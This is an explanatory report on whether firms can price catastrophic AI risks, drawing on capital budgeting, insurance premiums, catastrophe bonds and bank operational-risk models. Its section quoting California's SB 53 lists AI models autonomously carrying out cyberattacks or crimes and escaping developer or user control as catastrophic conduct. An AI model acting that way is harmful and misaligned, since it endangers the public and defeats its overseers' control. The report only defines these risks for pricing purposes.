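# Can Firms Price Catastrophic AI Risks in Their Investment Decisions?

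## What does it mean for a firm to price a rare disaster?

Companies that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide on most projects by comparing what they expect to earn with what they expect to spend. The possible costs of an AI project include very unlikely but very large harms, such as a cyberattack that a system carries out on its own or a weapon that someone builds with its help. Insurers and economists call this tail risk, because such outcomes lie at the far end of the range of possible losses. The worst AI harms have no loss history, meaning no record of similar past losses from which an analyst could estimate how often they happen and how much they cost. Firms do have such records for fire, flood and shipwreck, which are tail risks they have faced for centuries.

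A firm prices a rare disaster when it counts the disaster as a sum of money in its investment decision. It can then calculate how much less a project is worth if the disaster is likelier or larger, and how much a safeguard against it is worth.

### Which harms, and whose

Insurers use "catastrophic" for rare, severe events that cost roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Contributors to this plan for AI insurance include staff of insurers, brokers and AI companies. Trout and colleagues expect that private insurers could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They call larger risks "societal-scale risks", such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon.

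The other threshold is in a California law of September 2025, SB 53, which applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. (The law draws the line at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.) The online legislation archive AGORA, in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduces its text. A catastrophic risk, under the law, is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

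- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from the federal government's lawful activity, and from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

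These two thresholds overlap, but some incidents meet only one of them. An incident that killed 51 people through one of the listed kinds of conduct would meet California's threshold regardless of the damages. An outage at a large model provider might cost thousands of businesses a week's revenue and so count as a catastrophe for insurers, but outages are not on California's list. The insurers' threshold is more useful for budgeting because it is entirely in dollars, though California's is closer to what people usually fear from AI.

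It also matters who suffers the harm. Trout and colleagues distinguish a firm's own losses, as when an AI system damages its data, operations or reputation, from its liability to customers, business partners and the public. A firm bears its own losses directly, but it pays for harm to others only to the extent that a court, a contract or its own policy requires it to.

Nor do all firms face the same decision. A deployer, meaning a company that uses AI systems built by others in its own business, decides whether to adopt a system for one set of tasks. Its typical loss so far is modest: Air Canada had to honor a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. A frontier developer decides whether to release a model to everybody at once, and three such providers account for over 80% of deployments, by the figures that Trout and colleagues give, so a single defect can reach thousands of businesses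 together. (SB 53 uses "deploy" for the developer's act of making a model available to others, which is a different sense from the one in "deployer".)

### How a firm appraises an investment

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. Analysts therefore discount future sums: they divide each one by one plus a yearly rate, once for every year of waiting. Adding up the discounted sums and subtracting the initial outlay gives the project's net present value, or NPV:

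NPV = −I + E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + E₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here I is the outlay, E₁ is the cash the firm expects on average in the first year, and r is the discount rate. In an example from Ivo Welch's finance textbook (*A First Encounter with Capital-Budgeting Rules*), a project costs $100 and returns $200 a year later. At a rate of 10%, the $200 is worth $181.82 today, so the NPV is $81.82. The basic rule is to accept a project whose NPV is positive.

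The proper discount rate is the cost of capital, which is the return that investors could expect from similar projects elsewhere and that the firm must therefore offer them. In practice, managers often use a hurdle rate, a minimum return that they choose and require before approving an investment. Welch's *Capital Budgeting Applications and Pitfalls* reports, from a 2019 survey by John Graham, that large companies typically set their hurdle rate four to five percentage points above their cost of capital. Part of the reason is that managers suspect that they are too optimistic about their own projects and that their subordinates want funding.

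The cash flows in the formula are expected values, which are averages over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This matters most for rare disasters, because the expected value can be very different from the most likely one. Welch imagines a business with a 46% chance of making $1.2 million, a 44% chance of making $1 million, and a 10% chance of losing $10 million in a lawsuit. The most likely result is a gain of $1.2 million, but the expected result is 0.46 × $1.2 million + 0.44 × $1 million − 0.10 × $10 million, a loss of $8,000. A manager who plans on the most likely result would take the project when the expected loss is a reason to turn it down.

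Managers often plan around the most likely outcome. Ruback (2011) observes in *Downsides and DCF* that forecasts from firms and analysts are often too optimistic because they ignore unlikely downside events. If forecasts leave out lawsuits and storms, there is little reason to expect them to include events that nobody has yet seen.

### An invented example

Suppose a frontier developer is about to launch a model that will earn it $100 million a year. Each year, the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm to other people. The firm can pay at most $10 billion, because that is all it has to lose. These figures are invented, and they stay fixed from here on except where a later section changes one assumption at a time.

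Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over all possible losses. Here there is only one possible loss, so the expected loss is 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. If the firm counts all of it, the profit halves, but the launch is still worth making on these numbers. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would be worth up to $25 million a year.

The harm in the example is fifty times California's property threshold and probably more than private insurers could cover. The chance that nothing goes wrong over ten years is about 99%, so the firm would most likely book $100 million every year without the $50 million expected cost ever appearing in its accounts.

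### Three places for the disaster in the decision

The simplest place to account for the disaster is in the cash flows. The firm subtracts $50 million from each year's expected earnings, just as it would subtract rent. This only corrects the forecast. Damodaran (2011) points out that including bad scenarios in expected cash flows is not yet an adjustment for risk, though people often mistake it for one. A product that does $50 million of damage every year has the same expected loss as the launch, but its maker pays for the damage out of revenue, while the firm behind the launch must find billions in one bad year or fail.

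Risk capital is money that a firm holds so that it can survive a bad year. In *A Theory of Risk Capital*, Erel, Myers and Read (2013) define it as equity investment that backs a firm's obligations to creditors and others. Their theory is mainly about banks and insurers, but they note that all firms use such capital. Holding it is costly because the returns on equity are subject to corporate income tax and because shareholders have to monitor managers who have more money to spend. To value a project, they calculate its net present value as if risk capital were free, then subtract a dollar charge for the capital that the project ties up.

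A rougher way to calculate the charge is to set the yearly cost of risk capital equal to the return that the firm's owners require on it. If they want 10%, every $1 billion that the launch ties up costs $100 million a year, which is as much as the launch earns. So the second entry can easily outweigh the first. Insurers pass a similar charge on to their customers as part of what they call a risk load. How much capital a project needs also depends on the rest of the firm. Erel and colleagues use the example of a contract to buy or sell heating oil at a future date, which is a gamble for one company and protection for another.

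The third place is outside the sum, in a limit that no project may cross, however profitable. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats risks above a certain level as unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity, barring exceptional reasons. For an individual's risk of death, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. HSE also holds that society rejects some risks, however unlikely, because the consequences would be too extreme.

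Financial firms also set a different kind of limit, to protect themselves and their creditors. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, starts from a firm's risk capacity, the most risk it can take on with its resources. The board of directors then chooses a risk appetite within that capacity, and managers divide it into limits for each line of business. A board that applied this to the launch would have to ask whether it may accept a possible harm five times as large as everything the firm could pay. SB 53 pushes AI companies toward limits too. Large frontier developers choose their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they must publish how they define those thresholds and review their assessments and safeguards when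 they decide on a release.

A limit does not strictly price a risk, since no profit is large enough to justify exceeding it. That is useful when nobody trusts the probability, but HSE concedes that rules of this type can rest on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, and so lead to safety measures out of proportion to their benefits.

### Why a higher hurdle rate is a poor substitute

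Many firms do none of these things and simply demand a higher return from projects that worry them. In *The D(discount) rate is a receptacle for your hopes and fears*, Damodaran (2016) describes venture capitalists doing this to cover the chance that a start-up fails, and warns that it invites double counting. Firms can also easily add too much. McKinsey's *Avoiding a risk premium that unnecessarily kills your project* estimates that adding three percentage points to an 8 percent cost of capital can cut an acquisition's present value by 30 to 40 percent, but that a 50 percent chance of cash flows falling 40 percent short of plan would justify adding only about 1.5 points.

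Discount rates have a more basic fault when used to price rare disasters. They reduce a payment's value according to when it is due, and danger has no particular connection with time. Welch calculates the effect of using a rate of 8.8% where 8% is right. The error lowers the value of a payment due next year by less than 1%, and of one due in 30 years by about 20%.

We can compare the invented launch with a harmless research project, also invented, that pays $100 million once, in 20 years. A cautious firm could raise its discount rate from 8% to 13%, or keep it at 8% and deduct the expected harm.

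| Present value, in millions of dollars | At 8% | At 13% | At 8%, less expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch: next year's profit | 92.6 | 88.5 | 46.3 |
| Launch: profit every year, forever | 1,250 | 769 | 625 |
| Harmless project: one payment in year 20 | 21.5 | 8.7 | 21.5 |

The higher discount rate reduces the value of the harmless project by 60 percent. It reduces the value of next year's profit from the dangerous launch by 4 percent, and the value of the whole launch by 38 percent even if it runs forever. Deducting the expected harm halves the value of the launch and does not change the value of the harmless project.

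Raising the discount rate out of caution can even make a late disaster look less costly. Suppose the firm has listed the disaster among its costs, with an expected harm of $50 million in 20 years. The present value of that harm is $10.7 million at 8%, but only $4.3 million at 13%.

A firm should raise its discount rate only for a disaster that would reduce all its later cash flows. Ruback distinguishes such events from temporary setbacks, such as a large loss from bad weather, for which the firm should lower its forecasts and leave the rate alone. For a permanent loss, it should lower its forecasts and also raise the rate to reflect the probability of the event. If the disaster in the example would close the firm for good, the present value of its profits is $100 million × 0.999 / (0.08 + 0.001), or about $1,233 million instead of $1,250 million. The rate rises from 8% to 8.1%, far less than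 the usual increase of four or five points. The $17 million difference covers only the firm's own lost profits and excludes the $50 billion of harm to others.

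## How do insurers price disasters they have rarely seen?

An insurer that agrees to cover a disaster charges the firm a yearly premium. The firm could deduct this premium from each year's cash flow without having to estimate the probability of the disaster. How well the premium measures the risk depends on what the insurer included when setting it.

### From expected loss to premium

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

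Premium = expected loss + expenses + risk load

The losses here are claims, and the expenses include sales, inspections and claims handling. The risk load compensates the insurer for uncertainty and for the risk capital behind the policy, roughly at the return the insurer's owners require.

The risk load can be trivial or enormous for the same expected loss. An insurer that covers 10,000 workshops, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a fire that costs $1 million, can expect ten fires and $10 million of claims a year. If the fires are independent, the total stays close to that average. There would be more than 25 fires less than once in 50,000 years, so $15 million of capital on top of the expected claims is enough for almost any year. If the insurer's owners want a 10% return on that capital, the risk load is $1.5 million.

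The invented launch has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster. Insuring the $10 billion that the developer could pay has the same expected loss as insuring the workshops, $10 million a year, and the same maximum payout. But the insurer will pay either nothing or the full $10 billion, so it needs all $10 billion to be sure it can pay. At 10% of that sum, the risk load is about $1 billion a year, minus any interest the insurer earns on the money.

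The workshops would be just as expensive to insure if a single cause could burn them all down. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. With AI, the obvious such cause is a fault in one of the few models that most businesses depend on.

A common check on a premium is the loss ratio, claims divided by premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) puts the usual target between 40% and 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that the insurer charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests that it may have charged too much. (Trout, lead author on the plan for AI insurance, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems. The company did not fund the article.) At the usual target, a premium is roughly twice the expected loss. By the calculation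 above, the premium for the launch would be about a hundred times the expected loss.

### Simulated years in place of past ones

For common losses such as car accidents, insurers can calculate the expected loss from their own records. They cannot do that for a hurricane that strikes a given city once in 200 years, and even a long record goes out of date. Harry White of the data firm Verisk reports in the *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), from the disaster insurance trade publication Artemis, that average insured losses from severe thunderstorms in the United States rose from about $4 billion a year in 1998–2005 to over $40 billion in 2021–2025. Losses rose because more insured property stands in the storms' path and each claim costs more. Premiums based on the earlier average would cover only about a tenth of the recent losses.

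Insurers price disasters they have rarely seen with catastrophe models, which simulate events to make up for the lack of historical data. A storm model starts with a catalog of possible storms, each with a path, a wind speed and a yearly probability based on meteorology and past storms. A computer simulates thousands of years, drawing storms at random from the catalog for each year. For each storm, it estimates the wind at every insured address, the damage that wind would do to the type of building there, and the part of the damage the insurer would owe under its policies.

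The average loss over all the simulated years is the expected loss. The insurer uses the worst years to estimate how much capital it needs. In a run of 10,000 years, the 40th-largest loss is the one the insurer should expect to reach only once in 250 years. Insurers call such a figure a probable maximum loss, and Trout gives 1 in 100 years and 1 in 250 years as common standards.

Simulating more years adds no knowledge about storms, because the computer can only draw events that somebody put in the catalog. Its damage estimates are only as good as the engineering behind them, which is well tested for wind and roofs. Trout and colleagues list AI catastrophe scenarios and models of accumulation risk among the things the insurance industry still has to build. They also warn that models fitted to past losses will lag behind, since the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is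 doubling about every four months.

### What investors charge for remote disasters

Insurers do not usually publish how they arrive at a risk load, but both the expected loss and the price are visible for catastrophe bonds. Insurers use these bonds to pass disaster losses on to investors. The investors put up the full amount of the cover in advance, and the money is held in safe securities as collateral. They receive the interest on it plus a yearly payment from the insurer, called the spread. If the disaster happens, the insurer takes the money, and otherwise the investors get it back after a few years. The spread is therefore the premium for each dollar of cover, and anyone can compare it with the expected loss that a modeling firm calculates for each bond.

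Catastrophe bonds issued between April and June 2026 paid an average spread of 6.63% a year, or 2.29 times their expected loss, according to Artemis. That is equivalent to a loss ratio of about 44%, similar to that of ordinary insurance. The multiple was 3.14 in the same quarter of 2025 and 4.82 in 2023. It fell because more investors wanted to buy the bonds and accepted a lower return for the risk, not because hurricanes became less dangerous.

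Prices have continued to fall since. According to the fund manager Plenum Investments, the average spread across all outstanding bonds dropped from 6.07% to 5.05% in the year to the end of August, while the expected loss rose from 2.24% to 2.50%, the highest since the data began in 2010 (Artemis, *Catastrophe bond market coupon falls 4.5% in August*, 2026). By early November, spreads were at their lowest since 2017 (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, 2026). They fell further that month despite a small increase in its last week (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*, 2026).

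All these averages are for disasters that, according to the models, happen every few decades. Only 6% of the second quarter's bonds by value had an expected loss below 1% a year, and for the most remote risks the spread is only weakly related to the expected loss.

| Bond issued in 2026 | Expected loss per year | Spread per year | Spread divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aetna, safest notes: high medical claims | 0.01% | 2% | 200 |
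| Mangrove: Florida storms | 0.13% | 6% | 46 |
| Tokio Marine: Japanese earthquakes | 0.79% | 2.5% | 3.2 |
| Zenkyoren: Japanese earthquakes | 0.82% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Pool Re: British terrorism | 2.52% | 5.5% | 2.2 |
| Average, April to June | 2.89% | 6.63% | 2.3 |
| Kin, riskiest notes: US storms | 13.09% | 26% | 2.0 |

In the first row, Aetna, a health insurer, wanted cover in case its medical claims came in far above plan. Its safest notes had a modeled expected loss of 1 in 10,000. Artemis' *Aetna secures targeted $250m of reinsurance from Vitality Re XVII cat bond* records that Aetna first offered investors between 1.5% and 1.75% on these notes, but ended up paying 2%. Artemis reports that notes with a similar expected loss had paid 1.75% a year earlier, and takes the higher prices as a sign that investors will not tie up their money below a minimum return, however remote the risk. The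 riskiest notes in the same deal had an expected loss about a hundred times as high as the safest, but Aetna offered 4% on them, only twice as much.

The lowest-paying bond in the second quarter paid 1.95% and covered German floods. The two Japanese earthquake bonds paid only slightly more, although their modeled expected loss was about eighty times that of Aetna's safest notes. Artemis describes the lower of the two prices, 2.1%, as a great result for the insurer that issued the bond. So about 2% looks like the least that investors accept in 2026, a year when they are accepting less than usual.

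Besides the wish to earn something, a good reason for a minimum is that the model might be wrong. If a model puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that it has missed something and the true risk is 1 in 100, the expected loss roughly doubles. The same doubt would hardly change the expected loss on an ordinary storm bond.

### The launch at market prices

A fair premium, meaning one equal to the expected loss, is $10 million a year for $10 billion of cover on the launch. The developer earns $100 million, so it could easily afford that.

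Suppose instead that investors put up the full $10 billion as collateral and want a spread of 3%. This illustrative figure falls between the 2% on Aetna's safest notes and the 6% on Mangrove's, whose expected losses lie on either side of the launch's 0.1%. (Artemis reports that Mangrove, a first-time issuer, had originally offered more than 6%.) The developer would pay $300 million a year, three times what the launch earns, and $290 million of that would be risk load and expenses. Even at 2%, the developer would pay $200 million. Any spread above 1% would cost more than the launch earns, and none of the second quarter's bonds had a spread of 1% or less.

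An ordinary insurer might charge less because it does not have to set aside the full amount of a possible claim. It can count on its other policies not producing huge claims in the same year. But if its owners want a 10% return on capital, it could quote less than $100 million only by holding under $900 million against a possible claim of $10 billion. It would need a very large business in unrelated risks to pay the other $9 billion.

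Even the 3% looks optimistic, for two reasons. First, the market is small. The largest bond of the second quarter, for State Farm, was $1.5 billion, and the whole market had $65.6 billion outstanding at the end of June. Second, investors like these bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, whereas an AI catastrophe probably would affect it. Trout and colleagues estimate that, in a bad case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars by setting off a slowdown. Someone who held both the bond and shares would lose on both, and would want a higher return for taking that risk.

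The launch's expected harm to other people is still $50 million a year, even though the quote is $300 million. The spread is the price of having $10 billion ready, and a developer with well-diversified shareholders might reasonably keep the risk instead of paying it. But if nobody requires the developer to have the money ready, it can also leave the whole risk out of its budget, and a $300 million quote gives it a strong reason to do so.

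### When nobody knows the probability

So far the probability has been a known number. Ambiguity is uncertainty about that probability. In the simplest theory, it should not affect the price of a single policy. If the chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the expected loss is the same as with a known chance of 1%.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) tested how uncertainty about the probability of a loss affects the price of insurance. People with training in economics, including professional actuaries, priced insurance as sellers or buyers. In some versions of the task the probability was well established, and in others it was a best guess with real doubt about it. For unlikely losses, both sellers and buyers set higher prices when the probability was uncertain, and sellers added more than buyers. The effect shrank as the loss became more likely.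 When the loss was very likely, buyers would even pay less if the probability was uncertain, which suggests that they hoped for the best.

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros then surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), they found that all three groups asked for higher premiums when the risk was ambiguous. The respondents seemed to start from the expected loss and then adjust for their concern about insolvency, whereas the textbook seller considers only the expected loss.

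Insurers' prices also depend on where the doubt comes from. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues gave American insurers scenarios about floods, hurricanes and house fires. In some scenarios the experts agreed on one probability, in others they agreed only on a range, and in the rest each group of experts gave a precise figure but the groups contradicted each other. The insurers charged least when the experts agreed on one probability. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge most when the experts contradicted each other, but for fire they charged most when the experts agreed only on a range.

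These were answers to hypothetical questions, so they show a tendency, not actual prices. But they fit the behavior of the bond investors, who face real losses. Charging for ambiguity is also sensible for an insurer with many policies, because an error in the probability affects all of them together. Suppose the insurer of the 10,000 workshops thinks the true yearly chance of fire is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 in 1,000. It still expects $10 million of claims a year. But the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, rises from about $3.2 million to $5.9 million, and selling more policies does not remove the added uncertainty.

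This reasoning does not apply to a single policy on the launch. For one policy over one year, only the average of the plausible probabilities affects the expected loss. An insurer that asks for a higher premium than that average implies is either being cautious about its own survival or does not believe the average.

### Premiums before and after the first large loss

Trout has collected four cases in which insurers faced new kinds of catastrophe. Trout concludes that insurers competently price risks that they recognize but cannot measure well, but fail badly with risks they have not thought of. The cases mostly support this, though the evidence of competence is weaker than it first appears.

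**Nuclear accidents.** Electricity companies in the United States largely refused to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settled who would be liable and committed the government to covering the largest losses, and insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, to cover the rest. They had no reactor accidents of this kind on which to base their prices. In 1981, Chernick and colleagues inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government-commissioned Rasmussen Report of 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an accident about every four years, and the report's implies one every 200. According to Trout, a 1992 analysis of the accident record showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

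This is the best evidence in the collection that insurers can price a disaster without a loss history, but it has weaknesses. The 1981 figures came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so the premiums may already have reflected an accident. Premiums also include a risk load, so a probability estimated from them will be too high unless the load is removed first. In the Mangrove bond, for example, the spread is 46 times the expected loss. The insurers may have been right partly because their premiums included this load.

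The insurers' confidence grew with experience. Trout reports that the pool has been profitable and has passed less and less of its risk to reinsurers. Its inspectors also rate each site and add surcharges for the worse ones, and these ratings agree reasonably well with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings. The early price looked far too high compared with the official estimate, but it looks about right given what happened. However, it covered only a limited amount, and the maximum has not grown substantially since 1957 after inflation.

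**Terrorism.** Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in their standard commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then caused about $80 billion of damage, of which $32.5 billion fell on insurers, making them the most expensive event in insurance history at the time.

A price of zero was clearly too low, but insurers and reinsurers then abruptly excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. The premium that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout and colleagues add that the lack of cover froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. It is hard to prove that the new prices were too high, because a few years without an attack would be likely under almost any estimate of the risk. But the danger did not grow 275-fold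 in a few weeks, so most of the increase must have come from insurers noticing a risk they already had, just after they had lost much of their capital.

A market for models of terrorist attacks has since developed. Underwriters tell researchers that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing. In March 2026, Pool Re, which reinsures terrorism risk in Britain, sold a bond with an expected loss of 2.52% and a spread of 5.5%, according to Artemis. Investors charged about 2.2 times the expected loss for terrorism, about the same multiple as for storms. Governments still back much of terrorism insurance, so this price covers only part of the risk.

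**Pandemics.** Life insurers have always known that an epidemic would cost them money. They use past epidemics and models of how diseases spread to estimate how many extra deaths one would cause, and European capital rules require them to allow for a pandemic. Trout finds that they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Their prices before the pandemic look adequate, and they had little reason to rethink them afterward.

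Insurers of business property did much worse. Their policies paid for income lost when a business had to close, but the insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed that their wording excluded pandemics, and courts ruled against some of them. As with terrorism, they had charged close to nothing for this part of the risk without deciding to. This is called silent coverage, where a policy neither names nor excludes a cause of loss, so no premium is set for it. Most AI losses are in the same position today, according to Trout and colleagues.

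The two groups of insurers faced the same virus in the same year, but the life insurers had included a pandemic in their catalog of events, while the property insurers had not planned for a lockdown.

In 2017, two malicious programs spread around the world. WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion. Yet American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% that year, lower than in the years before, and their premiums stayed stable until 2019. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion in 2024, again without a large rise in premiums. Trout infers that insurers had allowed for such events. By Trout's standard, a ratio of 32.4% would suggest that cyber insurance was too expensive.

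However, the 2017 figure for cyber insurance leaves out much of the cost of NotPetya, which fell on insurers who had never meant to cover a cyberattack. The drugmaker Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies.

Claims on cyber insurance jumped in 2020 and 2021, and premiums quickly followed. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and therefore counts it as a failure to foresee COVID-19. Loss ratios and premiums later returned to their former levels, which supports that reading. But the insurers had promised to pay for cyberattacks whatever caused them, and they had charged too little to cover the attacks that came. Treating this as a failure to foresee the pandemic makes the insurers' record of pricing cyber risk look better than it was.

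Nobody has yet seen the kind of cyberattack that would test whether insurers charge enough. In 2023 the cyber insurer Coalition estimated the once-in-250-years loss for American insurers at $30 billion, ten times what NotPetya cost. The business has been profitable partly because policies contain many exclusions and limits for such scenarios. An insurer that charged nothing for a once-in-250-years attack would still, on average, have good results in 249 of every 250 years, so past profits are weak evidence that insurers charge enough for such an attack.

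## What happened when banks had to hold capital against rare losses?

Insurers can turn down risks they do not know how to price, but banks have had less choice. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, large banks had to hold capital against failures inside their own business, including kinds they had never suffered. Many calculated the amount with their own statistical models. This was the largest attempt yet to quantify rare failures inside firms, but in 2016 the regulators who had started it proposed abandoning the models.

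Those regulators belong to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for banks around the world. The committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from outside events. The definition includes fines and legal settlements but excludes poor strategy and reputational damage. A settlement for misleading a borrower is therefore an operational loss, unlike a loan that goes bad because the borrower loses a job.

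These losses can be very large. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests every year whether large banks would survive a hypothetical crisis. Its *Operational Risk Model* (2025) puts the tested banks' operational losses at nearly $450 billion between 2000 and 2023. Many stem from the 2008 financial crisis. For example, five banks agreed to a single $26 billion settlement over foreclosure abuses.

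### Simulating the worst year in a thousand

Banks mostly used the loss distribution approach. A bank might, for example, have recorded 100 operational losses of more than $1 million over the past ten years.

1. An analyst estimates the frequency of losses, which is ten a year here, and assumes that the number in any one year varies randomly around that average.
2. The analyst fits a curve to the sizes of the recorded losses. The curve gives the chance that a loss exceeds any given amount, including amounts larger than any on record.
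3. A computer simulates a year. It draws a number of losses, say eight, then draws a size for each from the curve and adds them up.
4. The computer repeats this many times and ranks the yearly totals. In 100,000 simulated years, the 100th-largest total is the 99.9th percentile, a loss that the bank should exceed in only one year in a thousand.

Basel II required banks to hold enough capital to cover losses up to that percentile. Statisticians call the loss at a chosen percentile the value at risk. In the general form of the calculation that Rachev, Chernobai and Menn describe, a bank divides its losses among eight business lines and seven types of event, calculates the value at risk for each of the 56 combinations, and adds the results.

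The procedure resembles insurers' storm models, but those also use meteorology and engineering to limit estimates of the damage a storm can do to a roof. Banks have no similar way to limit estimates of what a rogue trader or a lawsuit can cost, so they rely on the curve alone to estimate losses larger than any on record.

Banks therefore added other information. *Challenges of operational risk advanced capital models* discusses four inputs: the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, scenarios, and information about the bank's business environment and internal controls. For a scenario, managers imagine a serious failure and estimate how often it might happen and what it would cost. Scenarios, which are based on judgment, are the only input that could cover a disaster no bank has ever had.

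### Losses with no average

In some models of operational losses, the average loss is infinite. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes such models as particularly useful for catastrophic and operational risks, and shows that dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1 is enough to produce one.

If we read the result as a loss in millions of dollars, every loss is at least $1 million, one in ten exceeds $10 million, one in 100 exceeds $100 million, and so on. Losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute about $2.3 million to the average. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are ten times rarer but ten times larger, so they also contribute about $2.3 million. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average grows without limit as larger losses are included.

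The general form is the Pareto distribution:

Probability that a loss exceeds x = x^(−α), for x of at least 1

A smaller α means extreme losses are more common. The average loss is α/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The random-number example has an α of exactly 1.

No bank can lose an infinite amount of money. But if a bank's losses follow such a curve up to the limit of what it owns, its past average loss is nearly useless, because one new loss can exceed all the earlier ones combined.

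Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) warned in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* that such heavy-tailed losses can reverse the benefit of diversification in the banks' models. Independent risks, like the fires in the 10,000 workshops, normally need less capital together than separately, but when α is below 1, they need more. At an α of 0.8, two identical and independent risks need about 2.4 times as much capital as one of them, because a second source of losses adds another chance of a ruinous loss. A single business line with an α below 1 also makes the modeled average loss infinite for the whole bank.

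### How much data a 99.9% estimate needs

A bank would wait a thousand years, on average, to see a year as bad as the one it must prepare for. Even if a hundred banks pooled ten years of data each, there would be a 37% chance that none of those thousand years was that bad. This calculation assumes that the banks are alike and that their losses are independent, which the foreclosure settlement contradicts.

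*Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (Cope, Mignola and colleagues, 2009) examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data available to them. In a 2010 talk on the same subject, *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data*, Mignola called meeting the standard extremely challenging and many of the problems "insurmountable".

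At ten losses a year, the imaginary bank would have 10,000 losses in a thousand years, so it needs to know the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. This is close to the 99.9th percentile of the yearly total, because when losses are heavy-tailed, one huge loss usually accounts for most of a terrible year's total. If α is 1, that size is $10 billion. The largest of the 100 losses the bank has recorded would typically be around $100 million, a hundredth of that.

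But the bank does not know that α is 1. It has to estimate α from its 100 losses, with a usual margin of error of about 10% either way.

| α | Average loss | Capital at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $11 million | $4.3 billion |
| 1.0 | Infinite | $10 billion |
| 0.9 | Infinite | $28 billion |

All three curves fit the bank's loss records about equally well, but the highest capital figure they give is more than six times the lowest. The bank cannot tell from these records whether its losses have a finite average. It had a hundred relevant losses to work with, far more than an AI developer would have.

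### Why the Basel Committee dropped the models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) explained the decision after a review of banks' practices. The models were inherently complex, and banks built them in so many different ways that nobody could compare the results. This made capital requirements more variable and eroded confidence in the banks' capital ratios.

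This is unsurprising given the table above, since two banks with the same losses could make slightly different but defensible choices about the curve and end up billions of dollars apart. Banks also had an incentive to prefer the choice that required less capital. *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (Bailey, 2026) lists this incentive, scarce data, and reliance on judgment among US regulators' concerns about the models. Bailey, who chairs a body that promotes standards for measuring operational risk, supports removing the models from capital requirements.

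Some practitioners objected at the time. *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, accepts that the models had well-documented problems but calls the Committee's reforms radical and ill-conceived. The objection has some merit, because a bank that has to imagine its failures and estimate their cost may learn where it is vulnerable, even if the final estimate is poor. Bailey likewise thinks banks should keep modeling operational risk for their own use.

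The Federal Reserve still planned to use the loss distribution approach in its 2026 stress test, with changes that make the results less fragile. To estimate how often a bank will have the largest losses, it averages a figure based on the bank's own record with one based on the whole industry's, so a bank that has never had such a loss still gets half of the industry-based figure. To estimate the size of those losses, it draws from the worst 1% of losses at all the tested banks, scaled to each bank's assets. It simulates 250,000 outcomes and then picks a percentile based on how often recessions have happened, which is a far less extreme standard than one year in a thousand.

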